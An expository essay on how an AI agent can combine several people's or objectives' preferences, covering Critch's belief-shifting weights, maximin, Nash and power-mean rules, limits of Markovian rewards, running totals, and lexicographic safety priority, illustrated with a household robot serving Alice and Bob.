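| All to Alice if red, all to Bob if green | 27 | 27 |

Alice and Bob both prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet. But a robot that maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights after seeing the colour can't carry it out. With less than a third of the weight on Alice, it always gives Bob the whole cake. With between one and two thirds, it always shares the cake, and with more than two thirds, it always gives Alice the whole cake. At exactly one third, it is indifferent between sharing and giving Bob the whole cake, and at exactly two thirds, between sharing and giving Alice the whole cake. So no fixed weight lets it give the whole cake sometimes to Alice and sometimes to Bob.

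Critch proves that no other policy is better for both people exactly when the policy maximises

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some nonnegative weights. Here E₁ is an expectation under Alice's beliefs and E₂ one under Bob's, both from before the robot starts. An expectation is a sum over possible observations, so the part of this total that depends on what the robot does after observing o is

w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o],

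where P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities that Alice and Bob gave to o. The robot's actions after o don't affect what happens after any other observation, so it can maximise this part separately. It therefore acts as if its weights were now w₁P₁(o) and w₂P₂(o). In other words, it multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what happened.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, Saturday's weather changes them as follows.

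| Saturday | Alice | Bob | Shares of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 73% and 27% |
| Dry | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 22% and 78% |

Alice and Bob each expect, by their own forecasts, to hold 63 per cent of the weight on average, which explains why both accept the arrangement. If they repeated these forecasts every day, five rainy days in a row would be enough to give Alice more than 99 per cent of the weight.

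The rule has the same form as the one for discount factors, except that the new weights depend on what the robot observes. If the owners agreed on the probability of every observation, the weights would stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's sum. If they had different discount factors as well as different beliefs, the robot would multiply each weight by both numbers.

The calculation is the same as Bayes' rule for a robot that is unsure whether it lives in a world that works as Alice believes, where only her utility counts, or one that works as Bob believes, where only his does. Critch calls this uncertainty a fiction. Rain is evidence that Alice forecasts better than Bob, but it isn't evidence that her interests matter more.

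### Testing the rule on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell tested an agent of this kind in FrozenLake, a simple game in which it moves across a grid. Its first principal (a person it serves) wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move succeeds. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move has a 0.2 probability of sending the agent to an unintended neighbouring square. The researchers computed an approximately optimal policy using 331 sample points for the agent's belief about which principal was right.

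The agent first ran in a world where every move succeeded. It headed for goal 2, but by the ninth frame, after eight successes in a row, it had turned towards goal 1. Each success multiplied the second principal's relative weight by 0.8, leaving it at about 17 per cent of its starting value. The agent then ran in a world where moves could fail, and its first move failed. The first principal had considered failure impossible, so that principal's weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. No later observation could have restored the weight, so the rule heavily penalises anyone who overstates their certainty.

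Desai and colleagues also worried that a principal who is losing influence might end the cooperation. From each point on the two paths, they ran 100 simulations to estimate what the losing principal would still expect by their own beliefs. The second principal's expectations stayed high until the ninth frame and then dropped sharply, while the first principal's collapsed after the failed move. The experiment confirms that the agent settles the bet as the theorem predicts. But it covers only one grid and one pair of beliefs, doesn't compare the agent with one that uses fixed weights, and includes no people who could quit.

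### Whose forecasts the robot should use

Pitis objects that the bargain is socially suboptimal when the agent has better information than its principals, and would rather use a single set of probabilities. Suppose the robot knows that the cake is equally likely to look red or green. By the robot's probabilities, the bet is worth an expected 15 to each owner, less than the 20 each would get from sharing. Whichever colour appears, the owners' combined utility is 30 under the bet and 40 if they share.

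Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, offer a criterion that supports this objection. They accept trades based on different tastes, because tastes can't be wrong, but a trade based on incompatible beliefs may, they note, mean that someone is mistaken. They therefore count a change as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and there is a single belief under which everyone would prefer it. The cake bet fails this test because Alice prefers it to sharing only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third. The duel fails for the same reason.

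Critch had argued for the other side six years before Pitis's paper. People decide whether to share a machine by their own beliefs, so they must accept the shifting weights or "leave Pareto improvements on the table". If the shared machine isn't attractive enough, they may each get their own, which for states could mean an arms race.

The word "must" overstates this argument. Without the bet, Alice and Bob would each expect to get 7 less, but they would still accept a robot that shares the cake if their alternatives were worth less than 20. The argument is strongest when their alternatives are nearly as good as the deal. It doesn't apply to the taxi, because all the taxi's objectives belong to one operator, who can use the best forecast available.

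The argument also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If the robot could persuade them with its better information, their forecasts would converge and the weights would stop shifting. The two positions therefore conflict mainly when the robot knows more than its owners but can't convince them. Critch leaves open how people should trade information during the negotiation and how to stop them from misreporting their beliefs to gain influence.

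Under the update rule, Bob also loses influence over dinner because he misjudged the weather. A designer can avoid this by keeping separate weights for forecasts and interests. After a wet Saturday, the robot would give Alice's forecasts 73 per cent of the weight and Bob's 27 per cent, but still count their interests equally. With separate weights, however, the robot would have to refuse some bets that both owners want.

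## Nonlinear rules that protect the worst-served objective

Counting Alice's and Bob's interests equally doesn't guarantee that both of them get something. Suppose the robot has time for one project this summer.

| Plan | Alice's return | Bob's return |
|---|---|---|
| A: a garden | 10 | 0 |
| B: an outdoor kitchen | 0 | 10 |
| C: a small version of both | 4 | 4 |
| A fair coin toss between A and B | 5 expected | 5 expected |

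As Vamplew and colleagues objected, no weighted sum selects C. If Alice has even slightly more weight than Bob, the robot builds her garden and Bob gets nothing.

A designer who finds this unacceptable can use a nonlinear rule, under which a gain counts for more when it goes to whoever has less. The simplest is maximin, which values each plan at the smallest return anyone gets from it. By Harsanyi's theorem, such a rule must violate either an expected-utility axiom or Pareto indifference. Which one depends on whether the designer takes the minimum before or after averaging over chance outcomes.

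### Expected returns and realised returns

Let G be the list of returns that the owners actually receive, let E stand for the average over chance, and let u be the function that combines the list into one number. The designer can maximise either of two quantities:

- the utility of the expected return, u(E[G])
- the expected utility of the return, E[u(G)]

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each quantity. A company that processes large numbers of videos every day cares about its average power use and speed, so the first quantity suits it. A patient who undergoes a treatment once cares about how good their own outcome is likely to be, so the second suits them. The two quantities are equal when u is a weighted sum but can differ when u is the minimum.

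| Plan | Minimum of expected returns | Expected minimum of realised returns |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| Toss | 5 | 0 |

The first version favours the toss and so violates independence. A and B tie, so by independence they should still tie after the designer mixes each evenly with B. But mixing A with B gives the toss, worth 5, while mixing B with itself gives B, worth 0.

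The second version gives every outcome a number and ranks lotteries by the average, so it satisfies all the expected-utility axioms. It favours C, because the toss is certain to leave one owner with nothing. But Alice and Bob both prefer the toss, so the rule violates strong Pareto. It also violates Pareto indifference. If a fourth plan gave each owner exactly 5, both would be indifferent between it and the toss, yet the robot would value the plan at 5 and the toss at 0.

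The two versions conflict most when there is only one decision. If the robot tossed a new coin every summer for a hundred summers, each owner would almost certainly win about half the tosses, so the two versions would give nearly the same result for total returns.

### Leximin, the Nash product and power means

Maximin depends only on the return of the worst-served person, so it treats (4, 4) and (4, 9) as equally good. Leximin breaks such ties by sorting each list of returns from lowest to highest and comparing the lowest first, then moving on to the next lowest only if those are equal. It therefore ranks (4, 9) above (4, 4).

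This rule violates continuity. It ranks (4, 9) above (4, 4) and (4, 4) above (0, 0), so continuity requires some lottery between (4, 9) and (0, 0) to be exactly as good as (4, 4). But any chance of (0, 0), however small, pulls the lower expected return below 4, so every lottery that includes it ranks below (4, 4).

Both rules also compare Alice's utilities directly with Bob's, so their results depend on the arbitrary scale of each person's utilities. If we multiply all of Bob's utilities by 100, the lottery with the highest minimum expected return gives Alice a 99 per cent chance of her garden, because Bob needs only a 1 per cent chance of his kitchen to match her expected return. A designer who uses maximin must first decide what makes the two scales comparable.

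The Nash product avoids this problem. It ranks plans by

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the two people's expected utilities and d₁ and d₂ are what they would get without an agreement. The mathematician John Nash showed in 1950 that this is the only solution to a two-person bargaining problem that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: no available agreement is better for one person without being worse for the other.
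- Symmetry: if the two people's positions are interchangeable, they get the same.
- Scale independence: changing the unit or zero point of either person's utility doesn't change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the parties did not choose doesn't change their choice.

The last axiom is unrelated to the independence axiom for lotteries, which the Nash product violates. If both fallbacks are 0, the Nash product is 25 for the toss, 16 for C, and 0 for A and B. Multiplying Bob's utilities by 100 multiplies all of these products by 100, so their order doesn't change.

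But the result depends heavily on the fallbacks. Suppose Bob could rent another robot that would give him 4. The best lottery then has only a 30 per cent chance of building Alice's garden, which leaves her with an expected 3 and Bob with 7. The Nash product favours whoever has the better fallback, so it is better suited to a negotiation between two owners than to a designer who wants to protect the weaker one.

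Maximin and the Nash product with zero fallbacks both belong to, or border on, a larger family, the power means:

Mₚ = ((u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p), with p no greater than 1.

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks plans as the Nash product does, and as p falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. The family comes from axioms that the economist Gérard Debreu introduced, and Pitis discusses a version with six. The aggregate must rise with each person's utility, treat everyone alike, and change continuously. Its ranking must not depend on the utilities of people whom the choice doesn't affect, or on the common unit in which utility is measured. Finally, the aggregate must not fall when a transfer narrows the gap between two people.

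| p | A or B | C | Toss, using expected returns | Toss, using realised returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| −∞ (minimum) | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

C ranks above A for every p below about 0.76. But if the designer uses expected returns, the robot will never choose C while the toss is available, whatever p is.

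The generalised Gini rule is another compromise between the average and the minimum. It sorts the returns and gives the lowest the largest weight. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A scores 3 and C scores 4.

### Why a curved transform breaks expected utility

Debreu's axioms don't cover lotteries, so they don't guarantee that a power mean will treat chance consistently. At p = 0.5, the rule ranks plans by √u₁ + √u₂, and A and B each score √10 ≈ 3.16. If the aggregate is an expected utility, the toss between them must also score 3.16. But if Alice's and Bob's numbers are expected utilities, the toss is worth 5 to each of them and scores √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47. Under this rule, the aggregate and the individual numbers therefore can't all be expected utilities.

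This is why Pitis concludes that the individual and aggregate values can all be expected utilities only if the transform is linear. Taking the square root of Alice's value for every prospect leaves her ranking unchanged, but a lottery's new value is no longer always the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' new values.

The same curve is harmless when it describes the owners' own attitude to risk. Suppose the returns of 10 and 4 measure square metres of garden or kitchen, and each owner's utility is the square root of the area. Alice and Bob then each value the toss at half of √10, or 1.58, and C at 2, so both prefer C. An ordinary sum of their utilities also selects C, by 4 to 3.16, without violating any axiom. A designer who applied the curve to realised returns out of concern for equality would put the same formula in the robot's code. Only Alice's and Bob's preferences over lotteries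 can show whether choosing C respects their wishes or overrides them.

### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) objected that a weighted sum with equal weights rates a garden for Alice, a kitchen for Bob and a coin toss between them as equally good. He thought the toss was better than giving Alice the garden, because it gives Bob a fair chance. He was willing to accept independence for a person's own choices but not for society's, since society also cares about how it reaches its decisions.

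*Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* describes this intuition as the common view that a lottery for an indivisible good is morally better than simply giving the good to one claimant. It lists the view's conflict with Harsanyi among the problems that decision theorists have found hard to accommodate.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that policymakers are not exempt from the rules of rational choice. If anything, he thought, people should meet higher standards of rationality when they act for others than in their private affairs. A defender of Harsanyi can add that lotteries are useful because they prevent favouritism by officials whom people don't fully trust. This reason is weaker for a robot whose weights anyone can inspect.

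A designer can also try to satisfy both sides by describing the outcomes in more detail. "Alice gets the garden after a fair toss" then differs from "Alice gets the garden because the robot prefers her", and Bob may find the first less bad. The robot can rank the toss above A without violating independence, because the toss no longer leads to the same outcome as A. But if designers may split outcomes whenever a ranking violates the axiom, independence no longer rules anything out. The more detailed description is defensible only if Bob cares how he lost, and then his utilities should reflect that difference.

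### What happens after the coin lands

A robot that maximises the minimum of expected returns also has trouble acting on the result of the toss. Suppose the coin lands on A. Following the plan is now worth 0 by the robot's rule, while another toss is worth 5, so the robot tosses again. It will do the same after every toss and never build anything.

Limiting the robot to one toss doesn't help, since it would then abandon A for C, which is worth 4. If the robot foresees this, it can expect to end up with C whatever it does, and the toss that both owners prefer is unavailable.

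*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) defends agents that violate independence against this kind of objection. In its example, a mother has one treat for two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. After the coin favours the daughter, the son points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat, and asks her to toss again. The mother can reply that he has had his chance.

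Machina argues that the objection assumes an agent must ignore risks that are over. He compares a risk someone has borne to something they have consumed, which can still matter for what should happen next even though it is in the past. The agent can therefore keep judging its options as parts of the plan it started with.

| Plan, judged before the toss | Alice | Bob | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the result | 5 | 5 | 5 |
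| Toss again if the coin lands on A | 2.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Switch to C if the coin lands on A | 2 | 7 | 2 |

A robot that uses this table accepts the result and builds the garden. It satisfies dynamic consistency, but its ranking depends on the past, as it did under the weight-update rule for different discount factors.

This defence works only if the robot knows which past risks count. A replacement robot that arrives after the toss will choose a plan worth (4, 4) over one worth (10, 0) unless someone tells it about the coin. Bob may also have lost a toss over the car last year, or been unlucky with the weather. Machina's argument allows an agent to take such risks into account but doesn't specify how far back it should look.

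### Garrabrant's geometric averaging

Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, rejects the expected-utility axioms because his agents sometimes strictly prefer to randomise between actions, which no agent that satisfies the axioms does. His agents take the expected value of each utility function, then combine these values with a weighted geometric mean.

For Alice and Bob, the robot would maximise

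(E[u₁])^w₁ × (E[u₂])^w₂, with w₁ + w₂ = 1.

With equal weights, the geometric rule ranks plans as the Nash product does if both fallbacks are 0. Its weights are more intuitive than those in a weighted sum, because each owner's weight becomes the probability of building their project. If Alice has a weight of 0.8, the best lottery builds her garden with a probability of 80 per cent and Bob's kitchen with a probability of 20 per cent. A weighted sum would always build her garden, even if her weight were only slightly larger than Bob's.

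The rule also gives anyone with a positive weight a kind of veto, because a single expected utility of zero makes the whole product zero. A designer therefore has to choose each person's zero point carefully. The geometric rule also has the same difficulty with the second toss. Once the coin has landed on A, Bob's expected utility is 0 and the garden looks worthless, so the robot still needs Machina's kind of memory to finish the job.

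### What a Markovian reward can't express

Now suppose the robot chooses a job every evening. Gardening gives a reward of 1 to Alice, cooking gives 1 to Bob, and doing a little of both gives each of them 0.4. With a discount factor of 0.9 for both owners, doing the same job forever produces the returns of A, B and C.

If the robot tosses a new coin every evening to choose between gardening and cooking, each owner's expected return is 5. Maximin on expected returns therefore ranks this policy above both always gardening and always cooking. No Markovian reward can reproduce that ranking, because whatever rewards a designer assigns to the two jobs, the coin-tossing policy's expected reward is their average, which can't exceed the higher of the two.

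Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove this in general for objectives with a common, fixed discount factor. They count a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment and the reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training does produce. They show that if any Markovian reward reproduces the combined ranking, then some weighted sum of the individual rewards does too.

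Maximin fails this test unless one objective's expected return is never higher than any other's, in which case only that objective matters. Apart from similar special cases, the test also rules out maximising one return once another has reached a minimum, and counting how many objectives reach their targets.

Skalse and Abate compare the theorem to Harsanyi's but point out that it isn't a simple consequence of his. Harsanyi's theorem, as they state it, covers finitely many outcomes and every lottery over them. But an agent may face infinitely many trajectories, and its policies can produce only some of the lotteries over those trajectories.

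They explain the maximin result by noting that the best action may depend on what each objective has already received. The proof doesn't rely on this explanation, which fits realised returns better than the expected returns in their definition. For expected returns, the nightly coin toss is optimal and requires no memory.

A second theorem concerns a single objective. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, a new Markovian reward keeps the original ranking of all trajectories only if its returns are the old returns multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. This rules out the standard formulas for risk aversion. Suppose Alice's utility is the square root of her return over two evenings.

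| Evenings of gardening | Return | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1.00 |
| Second only | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Both | 1.9 | 1.38 |

The second evening adds 0.95 to Alice's utility if the robot didn't garden on the first, but only 0.38 if it did. A Markovian reward would have to add the same amount in both cases. So the robot has to remember what Alice has received, even when the curve merely describes her own caution, which violates none of the axioms.

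The theorem requires the same reward to work for every possible trajectory. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a nonlinear transform can work in some environments, for example one that branches like a tree and never returns to an earlier state. But a designer would need to know such an environment in detail, and the reward might not work elsewhere.

### Keeping a running total

Memory also lets the robot do better than C on realised returns. If it gardens and cooks on alternate evenings, one owner is certain to get 5.26 and the other 4.74. Tossing a coin once to decide who goes first gives each owner an expected 5 and guarantees each at least 4.74. So the two versions of maximin barely conflict when the robot can share its time, though they conflicted severely for a single summer project.

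Setting each evening's reward to the minimum across the two owners would be a mistake. That reward is Markovian, but an evening spent only gardening or only cooking would earn 0, while an evening spent doing a little of both (C) would earn 0.4. The robot would therefore choose C every evening, although alternating between gardening and cooking would give both owners more.

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, describe the repair. They add a running total R to the state, with one entry per objective. If the next rewards are r and the rule for combining returns is φ, the agent receives the single reward

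φ(R + r) − φ(R).

This is how much the step improves the combined value so far. Over a whole run, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only φ(final total) − φ(0). With discounting, the state must also include the current discount, γᵗ, which multiplies each new reward before it is added to the total.

Suppose φ is the minimum, there is no discounting, and Alice has received 10 so far and Bob 2. Another evening in the garden brings the totals to 11 and 2, which leaves the minimum unchanged and earns nothing, while cooking brings them to 10 and 3 and earns 1. If the totals were 2 and 10, the robot should garden instead. The kitchen and garden may look the same in both cases, so a robot without the totals can't make the right choice in both. Siddique and colleagues use the same totals with the generalised Gini rule.

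A running total records what Bob has received, unlike the weights that an agent stores when discount factors differ. If he misses a week of dinners while Alice gets her garden, the rule makes up for the missed dinners.

The drawback is a much larger state space. After 20 evenings of either gardening or cooking, there are only 21 possible pairs of undiscounted totals. With a discount factor of 0.9, each of the roughly one million possible histories gives a different pair. Fan, Tian and Peng (2022) prove in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that maximising the expected geometric mean of realised returns is computationally intractable, even approximately and even when the states are few enough to list in a table. They propose a learning method whose choices can change over time, and report that it outperformed weighted sums, mixtures of the policies that are best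 for different weighted sums, and memoryless choice.

Mertens and colleagues write that the state must include the accrued reward under both versions. For expected returns, this is true only if the policy cannot randomise. When all objectives share a discount factor, expected returns depend only on the discounted frequency with which the agent takes each action in each state. A randomised policy can match any such frequencies without remembering past rewards. *FairDICE* (2025) expresses each expected return as a sum over these frequencies and maximises a concave function of the returns, such as the sum of their logarithms, which ranks policies in the same order as the Nash product.

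### Results for language models

*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) applies a weighted power mean to language models trained on human preferences. The objectives are qualities such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, each with its own reward model (a program that scores answers). These programs score only complete answers, so there is only one step and no running total to keep.

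In their method, the designer sets a target, such as a minimum expected score on every quality. The method then repeatedly maximises a weighted sum, each time shifting weight towards the qualities that fall short, and averages the resulting policies. This avoids optimising the nonlinear rule directly.

In the summer example, suppose the target is at least 4.5 for each owner. If the first weighted sum selects A, only Bob falls short, so the second weighted sum puts all its weight on Bob and selects B. Averaging the two policies gives the coin toss, which meets the target.

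The experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, seven rounds of reweighting and p = 0.5. With equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, the new method missed the target by 0.015. Two methods based on weighted sums missed it by 0.078 and 0.103, and a model trained directly on the nonlinear reward missed it by 1.314. The new method also came closest under the other four sets of weights for this pair. However, the new method minimises the distance to the target, so the comparison favours it. Xiong and Singh suspect that the direct method did badly because it had to replace negative scores with zero, which left it with nothing to learn from.

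The target applies to expected scores, so a model can meet it while giving harmful answers. Suppose a model gives helpful but harmful answers to half of all prompts, scoring (10, 0), and harmless but useless answers to the other half, scoring (0, 10). Its expected scores are (5, 5), so it meets a target of 4.5, while a model that scores (4, 4) on every prompt misses it. A developer who wants every answer to be acceptable has to apply the nonlinear rule to each answer before averaging.

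### Results for agents that act over time

Siddique and colleagues use running totals to make an existing agent fairer without retraining it. They train a small additional network to predict how much each action will improve the combined value, and raise the probability of the actions predicted to improve it most.

They say they aim to maximise the welfare of expected returns, and criticise Fan and colleagues for maximising expected welfare instead. But their theorem shows that the reward φ(R + r) − φ(R) adds up to expected welfare. With the minimum as φ, expected welfare and the welfare of expected returns differ by 5 for the coin toss, so the theorem doesn't support their aim.

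The experiments had mixed results. In a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, the adjusted agents kept the two populations more equal than any other method did, including agents trained for fairness from the start. The results below are for agents trained with PPO, a common learning algorithm, on a simulated farm with several crops.

| Agent | Total reward | Reward from the worst-served crop |
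|---|---|---|
| Trained on the total | 700 | 0.01 |
| The same agent, adjusted afterwards | 804 | 0.03 |
| Trained on the generalised Gini rule | 483 | 52 |

The adjustment raised the total but barely helped the worst-served crop, possibly because it multiplies the original agent's probabilities, so actions the agent almost never took are likely to stay rare. With two other learning algorithms, training on the Gini rule from the start didn't protect the worst-served crop either. Its reward stayed below 0.1, though each configuration had only five runs.

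Mertens and colleagues study nonlinear effects on several timescales at once. In their example, an employer assigns three workers to three tasks with different levels of toxicity for 30 days. Exposure can be dangerous as a single day's dose, as a total over a month, or as an average over many months. The least experienced worker receives about 56 units a day on the most toxic task, while the most experienced receives about 17.5.

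They also consider successor features, a technique for predicting how much of each feature of the environment a policy will encounter. An agent with these predictions can quickly evaluate any reward that is a weighted sum of the features. The designer can add the danger of a single day's dose as an extra feature, even if that danger rises nonlinearly with the dose. But the technique can only compute weighted sums of features, so it can't in general express a nonlinear function of the monthly total.

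The researchers trained a separate agent for each timescale and a fourth for all three together.

| What the agent maximised | Schedule it learned |
|---|---|
| Utility of each day's doses | Keeps workers on the tasks that match their skill |
| Expected utility of the monthly totals | Rotates all three, with totals near the limit of 400 |
| Utility of the expected monthly totals | Rotates the two experienced workers and sacrifices the third |
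| All three combined | Sacrifices the third worker even more often |

Mertens and colleagues conclude that the choice of timescale changes the best policy, but the differences in the table may come partly from the four training algorithms, each of which they ran only three times. In their utility function, a worker with a monthly dose of x contributes 1/(1 + e^(0.02(x − 400))), so three workers at exactly 400 score 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total. If the third worker always does the most toxic task, the second the safest and the first the remaining one, the total is about 1.98, ignoring random variation in the doses. That schedule is better than the rotation under either monthly criterion, so the agent that learned to rotate had not found the best policy for its own objective.

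The sacrifice occurs because the curve flattens at high doses, so raising the third worker's total from 800 to 1,680 lowers the score by less than 0.001. By contrast, all the rules above that protect the worst-served objective give a loss to someone already badly off at least as much weight as an equal loss to someone better off.

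## Strict priorities and incomplete rankings

Maximin and the other nonlinear rules violate independence or a Pareto condition. A designer can instead keep both and relax either continuity, which lets one objective take absolute priority over another, or completeness, which lets the robot leave some plans unranked.

### Putting safety above the task

Suppose the robot can trim a hedge in two ways or leave it alone.

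| Plan | Chance of injuring someone | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the hedge | 0 | 0 |
| Hand shears | 0 | 4 |
| Power trimmer | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

Under lexicographic priority, the robot compares plans by safety and considers the value of the work only if the plans are equally safe. It therefore uses the shears. Leximin compares lists in the same way, but it starts with the lowest return in each list, whichever objective that belongs to.

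No weighted sum that subtracts a finite λ times the chance of injury from the value of the work can reproduce this ranking over all lotteries. At λ = 100,000, the trimmer scores 10 − 10 = 0 and ranks below the shears, which score 4. But a safer trimmer with a risk of 1 in 20,000 would score 10 − 5 = 5 and rank above them. The trimmer ranks higher whenever its risk is below 6/λ, and a larger λ lowers that threshold but never brings it to zero. Under strict priority, the shears rank higher whenever the trimmer's risk is above zero.

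For a fixed list of plans, a finite penalty can be enough to reproduce the ranking that strict priority gives. If any two plans have either equal risks or risks at least 1 in 10,000 apart, and the value of the work varies by at most 10, any λ above 100,000 ranks the plans as strict priority would. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. Strict priority therefore matters most when a designer has to state the goal before knowing which risks the robot will face.

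### Hausner's theorem and vector rewards

Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that a ranking of lotteries satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if each outcome can be assigned a list of numbers such that lotteries are ranked lexicographically by the expected values of the entries, with earlier entries taking strict priority. If the ranking also satisfies continuity, one number per outcome is enough, as in standard expected utility.

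These lists can be changed in more ways than ordinary utilities without affecting the ranking. Besides changing the scale and zero point of each entry, one can add any multiple of a higher-priority entry to a lower one. If the safety entry is minus the chance of injury, adding 1,000 times this entry to the work entry lowers the trimmer's work value from 10 to 9.9. The ranking stays the same because the work entry only matters between equally safe plans.

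Shakerinava and colleagues extend the theorem to sequences of events. They add the memorylessness axiom from the scalar case, but also allow an event to end the task by making all continuations equally good. These axioms lead to the recursion

u(e, then τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ),

where e is an event and τ is what follows it. The reward r(e) is now a list, and a matrix Γ(e) replaces the discount factor. With two objectives, the recursion becomes

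safety = r₁ + γ₁ × (later safety)

task = r₂ + γ₂ × (later task) + k × (later safety).

The discount factors γ₁ and γ₂ must be positive, k can be any number, and all three may vary with the event. Later task value can't enter the safety equation, because a large enough task gain could then outweigh a loss of safety. If the designer also adopts temporal γ-indifference with a constant γ, k is 0 and every objective has the same discount factor.

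The theorem as stated allows only finitely many entries, which is too few for some rankings. Suppose a machine's owner considers each extra day of operation infinitely more valuable than everything before it. The owner compares two lotteries over how long the machine runs by finding the longest run whose probability differs between them, and prefers the lottery that makes that run more likely. This ranking satisfies all the axioms but needs a separate entry for every possible length. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* describes the general form of Hausner's result, which allows infinitely many entries.

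Strict priority also avoids the impossibility theorem for different discount factors. Suppose the robot ranks plans by Alice's preferences and uses Bob's only to break ties. Moving one step back in time multiplies differences in value by 0.9 for Alice and by 0.5 for Bob. This doesn't change which plan either of them prefers, so the combined ranking is dynamically consistent without memory. It also satisfies strong Pareto and Pitis's sensitivity condition, and violates only continuity. But Bob's preferences matter only when Alice is exactly indifferent. In the work and play example, the agent would always choose whichever activity had priority.

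### A single unacceptable outcome

Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how many entries a ranking needs. Shakerinava and colleagues therefore propose an axiom called Safety First, under which one outcome is so bad that any lottery that could produce it is worse than every lottery that couldn't. Continuity still applies among the other outcomes.

The utility vector then needs only two entries, the first for safety and the second for ordinary utility. A safe outcome has utility (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility, and the unacceptable outcome has utility (−1, 0). The expected value of the first entry is therefore minus the probability of the unacceptable outcome.

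The axiom also determines which of two risky plans is better. If one has a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe and the other 3 per cent, independence allows us to remove the 1 per cent chance they share. This leaves a safe lottery and one with a risk of about 2 per cent, so the plan with the lower risk is better.

Over time, suppose an event brings a reward of r and the rest of the plan has a probability q of catastrophe. Then

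safety = −q

task = (1 − q)r + γ × (later task).

Safety has a discount factor of 1, so a catastrophe in ten years counts as much as one tomorrow. Task rewards count only if the robot avoids catastrophe to the end.

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that some deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal from every state if there are finitely many states and actions and each objective's discount factor is below 1. They take the objectives in order of priority, removing every action that isn't optimal for the highest one, then solving the remaining problem for the next, and so on.

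The condition on discount factors excludes the paper's own safety case, but the conclusion still holds there if the task's discount factor is below 1. If the robot only takes actions that keep the eventual probability of catastrophe at its minimum, that probability can't end up any higher, so the rest of the proof applies to the task.

### The objection from tiny risks

Strict priority lets any reduction in risk, however small, override any gain in the task.

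| Plan for the year | Chance of a serious injury | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the cupboard | 1 in a billion | 0 |
| Garden and cook every day | 2 in a billion | 1,000 |

The robot stays in the cupboard, even if its work would be worth a million. Alice and Bob accept larger risks whenever they cook for themselves. A robot that estimates risks from experience will also almost never find two options with exactly equal risk, so its actions would depend on random errors in its estimates and hardly at all on the value of its work. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that strict priority suits only objectives that can't be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

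One reply is to ignore small differences. Shakerinava and colleagues cite a 2015 algorithm by Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib that gives each objective some slack. For example, the robot could ignore differences in risk of up to 1 in a million.

| Tool | Injuries per million uses | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Shears | 0 | 1 |
| Small trimmer | 0.8 | 2 |
| Large trimmer | 1.6 | 3 |

If the robot compares tools in pairs, the large trimmer beats the small one, the small one beats the shears, and the shears beat the large one, which violates transitivity. The robot can avoid this cycle by measuring slack from the safest available tool. It then picks the small trimmer from all three tools but the large one if someone has borrowed the shears, so its choice between the trimmers depends on whether the shears are available, even though it doesn't pick them when they are.

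### Constraints and penalties

Another reply is to limit the risk and maximise task performance within that limit. A decision process with such a limit is called a constrained Markov decision process. Suppose the robot has three routes to the gate.

| Route | Chance of a collision | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Around the drive | 0 | 12 |
| Along its edge | 0.5% | 8 |
| Straight across | 2% | 5 |

Under strict priority, the robot goes around the drive. Under a risk limit of 1 per cent, it can take the edge. A penalty in minutes for each percentage point of risk can lead to any of the three routes. The robot goes straight across at a penalty of 1, takes the edge at 4, and goes around the drive at 10.

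A constraint treats all risks below the limit as equally acceptable, so it avoids the objection from tiny risks. But if every route exceeds the limit, the constraint can't guide the robot, whereas strict priority still selects the safest route.

The best policy under a constraint may have to randomise. If the 1 per cent limit applies on average, the robot does best to go straight across with probability one third and along the edge otherwise. Its average risk is then exactly 1 per cent, and its average time falls from 8 minutes to 7.

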